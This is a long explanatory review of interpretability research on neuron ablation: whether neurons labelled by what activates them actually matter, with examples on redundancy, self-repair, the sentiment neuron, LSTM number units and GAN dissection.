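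The accuracy drop in the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 measurements, so it will nearly always be positive, even for a neuron that does nothing useful. Each scene class has 200 test images. Suppose removing a neuron changes answers at random, so that an average of four images per class become wrong and four become right. The average change is zero, but the largest of the 365 drops will usually be eight or nine images, or about 4 percentage points.

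The problem is worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images in each. If an average of one image per class goes from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the largest drop in any class will usually be five images, or 10 percentage points.

Chance can't plausibly explain the effect of removing the bed neuron, after which the network classified a net 46 fewer pictures of youth hostels correctly. The two classes are also both places with beds, whereas random changes would tend to affect unrelated classes. Chance also doesn't easily explain why, for over half of the neurons in the layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. For the largest drop to reach 10 points by luck, about 23 images in a typical class would have to become wrong and another 23 become right, which is a lot of change from removing one of 256 neurons.

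To address chance more directly, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, which turns its neurons into an equal number of random directions, and removed those directions one at a time. They again scored each direction by its largest drop over the same classes and images, so luck should inflate the scores about as much as it does for neurons. The largest drops were still bigger for real neurons than for random directions, both in AlexNet and in the newer ResNet18.

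The control also roughly matches the size of the removals. A rotation preserves the total squared activation on each image, so removing a random direction takes away as much of it on average as removing a neuron. The control therefore makes chance an unlikely explanation. But like other random controls, it doesn't match the sizes on each class, and removing the bed neuron takes away far more on pictures of beds than removing a random direction does.

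Choosing neurons by the damage their removal causes also inflates another of their results. For each class, they removed the neuron whose removal hurt it most, then repeated this with the remaining neurons. The average class lost about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the most harmful choice at every step against a random one. It does suggest that a class depends heavily on a small part of the layer, but the neurons weren't chosen for their selectivity.

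A researcher can avoid the inflation by finding the worst-hit class on half of the images and measuring the drop on the other half. For testing a label, it's better still to choose the class before removing the neuron.

### Predicting which class suffers

Zhou and colleagues came close to such a test. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points and, for every neuron in the last convolutional layer, found the class most damaged by its removal. Using three of the copies, they fitted a model to predict that class from the neuron's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They then tested the model on the other two.

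The model predicted the right class for 38.08% of neurons. Using the correlation between a neuron's activation and the predicted probability of each class gave 38.28%, and using the overlap between the neuron's active regions and annotated concepts gave 38.67%. Averaging the three predictions gave 39.06%. Two copies of the layer together contain 512 neurons, so these percentages correspond to 195, 196, 198 and 200 correct predictions. Differences of at most five neurons are too small to be meaningful.

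Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time, so selectivity carries information about which class will be hit worst. A tougher baseline would always name the class that is most often hit worst, because some classes may be easy to disrupt, but the paper doesn't report one. Even a perfect method couldn't score 100%, because when several classes lose similar amounts, chance determines which is hit worst.

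The result is also weaker evidence for labels than it appears. The predictions came from a trained model that could do more than pick the class with the highest selectivity. It could learn, for example, that removing a neuron with high selectivity for several kinds of bedroom tends to hurt performance on youth hostels most. This makes sense for neurons that encode parts and features, but a researcher with only a label might do worse. Even with the model, more than 60% of the predictions were wrong.

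### Networks trained to avoid selective neurons

Ablation tests whether a trained network uses a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos asked a different question, which is whether networks need to learn selective neurons at all. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity index

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The average covers the convolutional layers but not the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify anything. They trained 20 copies of each network at each strength. The main results for penalised networks were:

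| Network | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut about 20-fold | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut 5-fold | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut 10-fold | Down about 1 point |

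Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested lowered it significantly, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%.

The penalty might spread a network's selectivity over combinations of neurons instead of removing it. To check this, the researchers searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. This maximum stayed above the selectivity of the single neurons, but it also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

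A network could also lower the index by adding the same constant to a neuron's activation on every image. If a neuron averages 3 on its preferred class and 1 on the others, its index is 0.5. Adding 10 to every activation lowers the index to 2/24, or 0.08, but the next layer can subtract the constant. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers also compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, a measure of similarity that ignores rotations and constant shifts, and the penalised networks still differed more from normal ones than from each other. Shifts could still account for part of the fall in the index.

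These results are good evidence that image classifiers can do without much class selectivity in single neurons, but not that a particular trained network can do without a particular selective neuron. An AlexNet trained with the penalty might recognise bedrooms just as well without any bed neuron, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied had one, and it lost 15 points on bedrooms when that neuron was removed. A neuron's label is a claim about the network it is in, so anyone checking the label needs the ablation result from that network.

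Even severe damage from removing a neuron doesn't prove that the network had to learn a neuron of that kind. As Leavitt and Morcos point out, ablation removes the neuron from a network that was trained with it in place.

### Selective neurons early in training

If networks don't need class-selective neurons, it's odd that they keep learning them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in how selectivity changes during training. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

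The researchers removed neurons progressively at several points in training, either in order of selectivity or at random. In most of the early and middle parts of the network, removing selective neurons did more harm in the first epochs than later, while removing random neurons did about the same harm throughout training. Even in the first epochs, removing random neurons did more harm in these parts than removing the most selective ones. Removing selective neurons did more harm than removing random ones only in the last part of the network.

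They then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the early and middle layers. A strong penalty from the start of training significantly lowered accuracy, but the same penalty made little difference if it began just one epoch later. The researchers suggest that selective neurons provide crude shortcuts at first, when the network is still nearly linear, and that those in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from this phase.

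The shortcut explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also made the networks much worse, so early training may be sensitive to any strong extra term in the loss, rather than specifically to a lack of selective neurons. A mild penalty on selectivity did little harm no matter when it began, which fits the earlier results.

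A neuron's depth affects how well its class label predicts the damage done by removing it. In the last layers, a label has a reasonable chance of predicting some damage, but in early layers the same label may describe a response that the trained network hardly uses.

### Ten perfectly selective neurons

In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) measured both selectivity and causal effect for ten neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. The neurons had labels such as "fire", "sailboat" and "Arabic alphabet". A neuron's selectivity score is roughly the chance that a random picture of its labelled concept activates it more than a random picture of something else. Nine neurons scored 1.000 and the tenth scored 0.999.

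To measure causal effect, Bocini set each neuron's activation to zero and then to double its normal value, on pictures of its concept. The effect is the average distance that CLIP's final summary of the image moved, relative to the summary's original length and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It ranged from 0.084 for "mushrooms" to 0.310 for "fashion model". (A caption in the thesis describes the "Arabic alphabet" neuron as having zero causal effect, but the table gives it 0.207, which is above average.)

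In Bocini's data, neurons with nearly identical selectivity can differ almost fourfold in how much they affect the output. The correlation between selectivity and causal effect was 0.106, but this is almost no evidence that the two are unrelated. Bocini chose neurons that were already highly selective, so their selectivity scores barely differ, and with only ten neurons, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.56 to 0.69.

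The causal score also doesn't measure damage. It combines the effects of removing the neuron and amplifying it, and it measures how far the summary moved, not whether CLIP became worse at anything. It covers only pictures that contain the concept, so a neuron that affected every image equally could score as well as a specialised one.

### Selective neurons in language models

Several studies from 2026 score damage separately for the labelled concept, as Zhou and colleagues did, and most find the same pattern in other kinds of model. In Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, the concepts are different senses of one word, such as "bank" as a financial institution and "bank" as a riverside. A neuron counted as selective if its average activations for the two senses differed by more than two standard deviations. The researchers replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time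 in GPT-2 with their means, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. The results cover 53 words:

| Neurons removed | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Active, but not selective | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing each group mainly damages predictions for its own sense, which is a double dissociation. The control neurons in the third row had above-median activations, so the damage from removing the selective groups isn't just a result of removing active neurons. Removing random neurons improved the predictions by about as much as removing the sense-A neurons worsened them, so an effect of half a point is not large in this experiment, though 2.62 is.

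*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found the same contrast between specific and overall damage for directions in GPT-2 that were each selective for one name. On prompts where that name was the answer, removing the direction lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.67, from a typical level of about 3.7. Removing it had essentially no effect on other prompts. Removing 15 of these directions at once lowered overall accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that zeroing class-specific neurons in an audio model affected their own classes, such as classical music and jazz, more than zeroing random neurons did.

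The evidence for whole languages is less consistent. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 language models with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. Removing Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but in 12 of them, removing English-selective neurons didn't hurt English measurably more than Chinese. In those 12, the Chinese result could simply mean that the model's Chinese is easier to disrupt. The sum of the two effects was positive in every model, but a large Chinese effect can make the sum positive on its own. The selection method also multiplied each activation by an estimate of its influence on the output, so the study didn't test selectivity alone.

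Even when removing selective neurons does a lot of damage, their selectivity may not be the cause. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain imaging to identify "language-selective" neurons by their responses, and found that zeroing them harmed language models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the method may have picked outlier neurons, whose removal would disrupt later layers whatever the task.

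### Choosing neurons by their effect instead

Attribution is another way to guess which neurons matter. It estimates the effect of changing a neuron's activation from the slope of the model's output with respect to that activation. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, compared attribution with selectivity in a model that fills in hidden parts of radar images. Speckle, a grainy noise in these images, makes the model's reconstructions worse. Singh and Krishna looked for neurons that would repair the damage when set to their activations on a clean version of the image.

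Restoring 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle made the reconstructions slightly worse (a recovery of −2.5% of the lost quality). Restoring 64 other neurons, chosen by attribution, recovered 44.1% on new scenes. When the researchers restored those 64 but held the speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained.

Most of the selective neurons were in later layers than the other 64, so the comparison isn't quite even. But in a follow-up on deeper layers with equal numbers of neurons, attribution still recovered 18.8% and selectivity −3.1%. Attribution has an advantage because it uses the score that the researchers want to improve, although testing on new scenes limits that advantage.

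The selective neurons did respond to speckle, or more precisely to the skewed distribution of brightness it produces, so the result doesn't make the label "speckle" wrong. But it would be a mistake to assume that the noise does its harm through the neurons that respond to it most.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they used attribution to select the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect, then measured how much removing them harmed the other 45. The tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Removing language neurons had the most specific effect, lowering accuracy by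 20.4% on other language tasks and by under 0.5% on tasks from other domains. These models therefore contain groups of neurons whose removal harms some abilities much more than others. But the researchers chose the neurons by estimated effect, so the experiment provides no evidence that choosing them by selectivity would have identified the same ones.

### What is still unexplained

Measuring damage separately for each class resolves most of the conflict between the two 2018 papers, but it doesn't explain why removing selective neurons from early layers does less total damage than removing others, which both Morcos and colleagues and Ranadive and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the selectivity index depends only on the ratio of a neuron's average activation on its preferred class to its average on the others. A neuron with averages of 0.01 and 0.001 scores as high as one with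 averages of 10 and 1, but zeroing the first neuron changes almost nothing. If early layers contain many nearly silent neurons with high indices, removing selective neurons there will appear to do little damage. Comparing neurons with similar average activations would test this.

It's also unclear whether selectivity predicts damage less well as models grow. Ait Hou and Hwa found that removing sense-selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing matched groups of neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) studied much smaller models, with up to 57 million parameters outside their word embeddings. Neurons selective for the agent of a sentence (who did something) were important in the smallest of these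 models but interfered with the task in the larger ones. Neurons selective for time were important at every size.

Larger models may spread each concept over more neurons, or their specialised neurons may be harder to find from responses alone. The results of Han and colleagues fit the second explanation somewhat better, but they concern broad abilities rather than word senses or grammatical roles. It would help to separate these explanations if researchers chose neurons by both selectivity and attribution in the same large language model, then measured the damage on the same concepts.

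## Why can a network lose a correctly labelled neuron without harm?

Removing a correctly labelled neuron can leave a network's performance unchanged for three reasons. Other neurons may carry the same information, later layers may compensate for the loss, or the test may be easy enough for the network to pass another way. Ablation can also make a wrong label look right, because removing a wrongly labelled neuron sometimes does exactly the damage that the label predicts.

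### Two bicycle neurons

Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1 on every picture with a bicycle and 0 on all others. The next layer outputs "bicycle" whenever A + B is above 0.5. A third neuron, C, has the same activations, but no later neuron uses its output.

| Removed | A + B on a bicycle picture | Bicycles recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | All |
| A, B or C alone | 1 or 2 | All |
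| A and C | 1 | All |
| A and B | 0 | None |

All three neurons respond to bicycles and to nothing else. The network uses A and B and ignores C, but removing any one of the three does no damage. Removing A and B together does cause damage, which distinguishes them from C. Measuring how far A + B is above the threshold would also show that A matters, but not if the next layer uses the larger of A and B instead of their sum.

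*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) proves that a backup component can be indistinguishable from a useless one as long as the rest of the network is intact. Both can have the same activations, slope and single-ablation effect, so no score based on those measurements can separate them.

A simple way to look for redundancy is to compare joint damage with single damage:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

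Here the interaction is 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 points. It is negative when a task needs both neurons. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) describes two on/off neurons for which the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Neither activation alone gives any information about the class, so neither neuron would get a class label. But if the two classes are equally common, removing either neuron cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, and removing both cuts it no further. The interaction is then 50 − 50 − 50 = −50 points.

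### How much can a layer lose?

Amjad and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs, using 35 to 50 copies of each network. Because removing a single neuron often has a negligible effect, they used cumulative ablation, which removes more and more neurons without restoring any. They cite Meyes and colleagues, who removed neurons both singly and in pairs and often found that removing a pair did more damage than the two single removals added together.

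In the CIFAR-10 networks, the fourth hidden layer had 500 neurons. Amjad and colleagues ranked them by how informative they were about the class, and had to remove about the top 250 before the network could no longer classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so removing one correctly labelled neuron from the 250 would probably make no difference.

Redundancy can also make informative neurons seem unimportant. When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons across the whole digit network, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing random ones. As with Morcos and colleagues' pooled correlation, the cause was a difference between layers. The least informative neurons were mostly in the first layer, which provides all of the second layer's input. Neurons in the second layer were more informative but also more redundant. Within a single layer, removing the most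 informative neurons generally did the most harm, although this was less clear in networks with batch normalization or without ReLU.

Some concepts need more neurons than others. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) found that translation networks concentrated information about months in a couple of neurons but spread information about nouns, verbs and adjectives over several dozen. Removing one "month" neuron is therefore more likely to do visible damage than removing one "noun" neuron, even if both labels are correct.

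Dalvi and colleagues also removed ranked groups of neurons. One ranking scored each neuron by how closely its activations matched those of some neuron in a separately trained copy, on the theory that important neurons emerge repeatedly. Removing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5%, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. When they instead ranked neurons by how well they identified parts of speech or word meanings, removing the top ones did less damage. The neurons that best encode a grammatical property aren't necessarily the ones that translation depends on most.

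### The sentiment neuron

Removing one of the best-known labelled neurons in a language model gave ambiguous results. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 neurons to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time. A threshold on a single neuron could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. Fixing the neuron's value high or low made the network write positive or negative reviews, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

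Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, then tested how well a classifier could do without the neuron:

| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | Product reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
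| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On the Stanford sentences, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, or about two sentences, which is too little to support the paper's suggestion that the neuron can interfere. The researchers also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 random neurons each, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. Other neurons therefore carry a lot of information about sentiment, though it took about 100 of them to match this one.

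However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, and trained a new classifier on the rest. The neuron was still working while the language model read each review, so the other neurons could have received information about sentiment from it. The new classifier could also rely more on neurons that the old one had hardly used.

Retraining can make a big difference, as Dalvi and colleagues found with a classifier that identified English parts of speech from a translation network's activations. The classifier was 93.5% accurate with all the neurons.

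| Neurons kept | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Least informative 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The least informative neurons were almost useless to the original classifier, but a new classifier trained on them worked fairly well. Much of the new classifier's accuracy may come from recognising the word, since choosing each word's most common part of speech gives 91.6% accuracy. Testing the original classifier shows what it relied on, while retraining shows what information is available.

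The sentiment neuron therefore responds to sentiment and can drive the output, but these experiments don't show whether the language model needs it. Later models may not have a comparable neuron. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single direction captured most of the sentiment information in a range of models, and that intervening on it affected their behaviour.

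### The number units

Removing single neurons had much clearer effects on grammatical number. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a language model with 1,300 neurons. They gave it the start of a sentence, such as "the boy near the cars", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". They then zeroed each neuron in turn. Two of them, 988 and 776, had exceptionally large effects:

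| Start of the sentence | Neuron removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| The boy | 988 | 100% | Fell by less than 10 points |
| The boys | 776 | 100% | Fell by less than 10 points |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Removing neuron 988 did substantial harm only when the subject was singular, and removing neuron 776 did so only when the subject was plural, which is a double dissociation.

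The network still got the easy sentences right because at least ten other neurons track the number of the most recent noun. These neurons favour the correct verb after "the boy", where the most recent noun is the subject, but the wrong one after "the boy near the cars", where the most recent noun is "cars". When Lakretz and colleagues removed the ten neurons, accuracy on the easy sentences fell significantly more than when they removed random groups of ten.

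"Singular subject" is a good label for neuron 988, but a researcher who tested the label only on sentences like "the boy greets the guy" would have rejected it. Natural sentences aren't necessarily a better test. On one collection of them, removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing neuron 988 had no similar effect. To test such a label fairly, a researcher needs inputs on which the easier route gives the wrong answer.

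*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up in Italian, found the pattern across 20 networks of the same size with different random starting points. The study ranked neurons by how much removing each one alone reduced performance, then removed the top one, the top two and so on. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average performance fell to chance after two removals, and every network reached chance with fewer than four. After more removals, the networks chose the singular verb most of the time. For gender agreement, performance was close to chance after three removals.

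### When later layers compensate

In transformers, the design behind most current language models, removing one component can change what later ones do in a way that partly makes up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* reported that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training and could teach a network to cope with losses. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and found self-repair across many later layers in different models, though it was noisy and usually incomplete. One source was a small set of neurons that normally erase part of the output of earlier components.

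Gong and colleagues describe an example in GPT-2 small, which ranks "Mary" above "John" by a margin of 2.57 when given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three attention heads that help produce the correct name changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

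Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair comes from components that were already counteracting the one that was removed. Suppose an important neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 2. Removing the important neuron takes away the 5, but the later neuron also stops subtracting 2, so the score falls by only 3. The later neuron appears to compensate for the loss because it is no longer lowering the score.

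To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' true/false signal, λ, from its normal value of 1 through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions supported the verdict:

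contribution = own part + γ × λ

A negative γ means that the later neuron opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. The results were much closer to straight lines than to the flat line and sudden rise expected from a backup that switched on only after a failure. Of the 81 neurons and directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of them.

This is good evidence for constant opposition in one task, but it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. The researchers chose the 81 for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Either kind of compensation can make the damage from ablation smaller than the neuron's own contribution to the output.

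### Wrong labels that pass

A wrongly labelled neuron can pass an ablation test if it performs a general function that the task depends on. In the English network studied by Lakretz and colleagues, neuron 1150 is one of the neurons that track sentence structure. It is active from the subject until the verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and its connections make neurons 776 and 988 keep their stored information during that time.

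When the researchers removed the structure-tracking neurons as a group, accuracy fell significantly on most of the sentences with a noun between subject and verb. Agreement suffered with both singular and plural subjects, which suggests that "grammatical number" would be the wrong label for the group, even though the drop in accuracy alone would have seemed to confirm it.

A mislabelled neuron can also pass the test because it encodes something that often appears with the labelled concept. Suppose a neuron labelled "bicycle" really responds to roads, and removing it makes the network misclassify 10% of pictures with a road and no others. If 90% of bicycle pictures show a road but only 20% of the rest do, target damage is 9 points and off-target damage is 2, so the label seems correct. To expose the mistake, the experimenter would have to test pictures of bicycles without roads, where there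 is no damage, and pictures of roads without bicycles, where the damage is 10 points.

### When removing neurons raises the score

Noise can produce both kinds of error, especially when a model can barely do the task to begin with. Griffiths and Musolesi removed neurons selective for a semantic role, such as the agent of a sentence or the time of an event. They then trained the model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" and scored it on questions about that role:

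| Parameters outside embeddings | Agent score after removal | Change | Time score after removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 0.0% | −2.9 | 2.4% | −2.4 |
| 3.2 million | 11.5% | −1.9 | 9.8% | −4.9 |
| 18.9 million | 14.4% | +1.9 | 22.0% | −2.4 |
| 56.7 million | 24.0% | +14.4 | 7.3% | −4.9 |

The researchers base their claim that agent neurons interfere in larger models on these figures, but the scores were very low even before any neurons were removed. The largest model scored 5.4% overall on this test's questions, compared with 65.8% in the study's main experiment. Two of the models scored zero on location questions before the removals, so removing neurons couldn't have lowered those scores.

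The published percentages fit a test of 500 questions, of which 104 were about agents and 41 about times. If so, each fall in the time score represents only one or two questions, and the two falls in the agent score represent three questions and two questions. The rise of 14.4 points would be 15 questions, which is harder to dismiss. But every figure comes from a single training run, and a different random seed might have given a different result.

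Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the experiment on existing models, using five seeds and removing random neurons as a control. This time they removed the neurons after training the part that answers questions, so the models couldn't adapt to their removal.

| Model | Parameters | Change in agent score | Change with random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
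| GPT-2 | 124 million | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |

Within each family, removing agent neurons did much less harm in the larger models. That part of the original finding is well supported, but the large improvement didn't recur. Removing time neurons also had less consistent effects than before, lowering the score by 3.9 points in the larger GPT-2 but only 0.5 in the smaller one.

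The declining effect doesn't necessarily mean that agent neurons change their function as models grow. The larger models also lost a smaller share of their neurons, because the researchers selected at most 20 role-selective neurons per layer in their own models. That is up to 3.9% of a layer in the smallest of these models and up to 0.65% in the largest.

### Better tests and what they cost

Joint ablation can reveal redundancy, but it's rarely possible to try every group. A network with 1,300 neurons has 844,350 pairs and about 365 million groups of three. Lakretz and colleagues avoided this problem by jointly ablating the neurons whose individual removal did the most damage. That works when single removals have some effect. It would miss bicycle neurons A and B, because removing either one alone does no damage, so they would rank alongside neurons that the network never uses.

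Gong and colleagues' method is designed for this case. It starts by removing a component that the researcher already suspects is important, then measures how much the effect of removing each other component grows:

growth = effect of removing the candidate after the first loss − its effect in the intact network

Removing A first raises the effect of removing B from 0 to 100 points but leaves the effect of removing C at zero. The method needs two runs of the test set per candidate, plus two shared runs, so checking 1,300 neurons would take about 2,600 runs. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, while the best ranking based on the intact network did so 67% of the time. So far, this evidence covers attention heads, not single neurons.

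Choosing a group by its members' activations takes less computation but is less reliable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* that an earlier study picked "emotion neurons" this way, and that removing them had inconsistent or trivial effects. Wang and colleagues instead chose the neurons that contributed most to an emotion direction. In each layer, removing the top two to four sharply reduced the model's activation along that direction, and removing up to 128 reduced it little further. However, they measured the effect along the same directions they had used to choose the neurons, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

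Removing a large group of neurons is more likely to disrupt the network generally, and some members may be mislabelled even if the group as a whole passes the test. Even a large group may be too small to show an effect, since Antverg and Belinkov found that a model could lose hundreds of informative neurons without making more errors. Random groups of the same size are again a useful control. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained classifiers on BERT's activations and then kept only a fifth of the neurons. For parts of speech, the most informative fifth gave 90% accuracy and a random fifth gave 28%. For a more complex grammatical task, the figures were 75% and 71%, so success with the chosen neurons was weak evidence that those neurons in particular mattered.

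Self-repair calls for a different remedy, which is to stop later layers from reacting:

1. Run the network normally and save the output of every later component.
2. Run it again without the neuron, but force the later components to keep their saved outputs.
3. Compare the final outputs. The difference is the neuron's direct effect.

In the example where a later neuron subtracts 2, the direct effect is 5 and ordinary ablation gives 3. The direct effect better measures what the neuron itself adds to the output, while ordinary ablation better measures how much the network would lose without it.

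This method misses any effect a neuron has through later components. Neuron 1150 matters because it controls the number units, so holding those units fixed would hide most of its importance. One compromise is to hold only the suspected backups fixed. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2's three main heads and held the heads their method had found at their normal outputs, the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply.

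Repeating a test with several random seeds guards against chance results, but what the repeats show depends on which part of the experiment changes. Repeating the fine-tuning or drawing new random control groups shows whether the measured damage is stable. Retraining the whole network shows whether similar neurons tend to emerge, but it takes far more compute. Griffiths and Musolesi's largest model, which was tiny by current standards, took about 400 GPU hours, so training 20 copies would take about 8,000.

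A neuron's label can be right even if no similar neuron appears in another trained copy of the network. When one appears, it may differ from the original. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own version of the review model and again found a neuron that strongly predicted sentiment, but with the opposite sign.

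## Can a label predict what a neuron does to the model's output?

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron. Even an accurate label of this kind can be a poor guide to the neuron's effect on the output, because a neuron in a language model may respond to one topic and make the model more likely to write about another. Several research groups therefore test what activates a neuron separately from how it affects the output, and some now label neurons by their effect on the output.

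### Trees, doors and chairs

Labels predicted effects most clearly in early work on image generators. Bau and colleagues studied a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a church. They labelled a neuron "tree" because trees tended to appear in the finished picture wherever the neuron had been active, so the label already described the neuron's relation to the output, though only as a correlation. The neuron can't have been detecting a tree, because it is active before the picture exists.

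The interventions tested whether the correlation was causal. Switching off the 20 best "tree" neurons removed more than half the area of trees, and the generator drew the walls and windows that the missing trees would have hidden. Those walls and windows are better evidence for the label than the loss of trees alone, because a general disturbance would probably have left a blur in their place.

To add doors, the researchers raised each of 20 "door" neurons to the threshold for the top 1% of its activations. The label correctly predicted the kind of object that appeared, but the same setting produced doors of different sizes and styles, depending on the surrounding building. A door was easiest to add on top of an existing window.

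Some objects are harder to remove than others. *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier paper on the same method, describes removing 20 neurons at a time from a model that generates images of conference rooms. Removing the neurons for people, curtains or windows got rid of most of those objects, but removing the neurons for chairs only made the chairs smaller and sparser. The paper's explanation is that chairs more or less define a conference room, while curtains are optional, so the generator can't leave chairs out as easily. If that's right, the remaining chairs are weak evidence against the "chair" label.

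The same paper also tested a label for visual flaws rather than for an object. Removing 20 neurons associated with these flaws reduced the pictures' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random neurons barely changed it (43.17).

### The neuron that adds "John"

A language model's neurons usually get their labels from the other side, from the text that activates them. In a transformer, each token has a running state, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. A neuron's contribution is:

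new state = old state + a × w

The activation a depends on the input, but the vector w is fixed once training ends, so the neuron can only add more or less of w, or its reverse when a is negative. A label based on a describes when the neuron contributes, but not the effect on the output, which depends on w and on how later layers process it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model made by Meta. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 activates and adds "John" both when the model is about to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about to name John as the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone reading the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, because the two concepts look unrelated.

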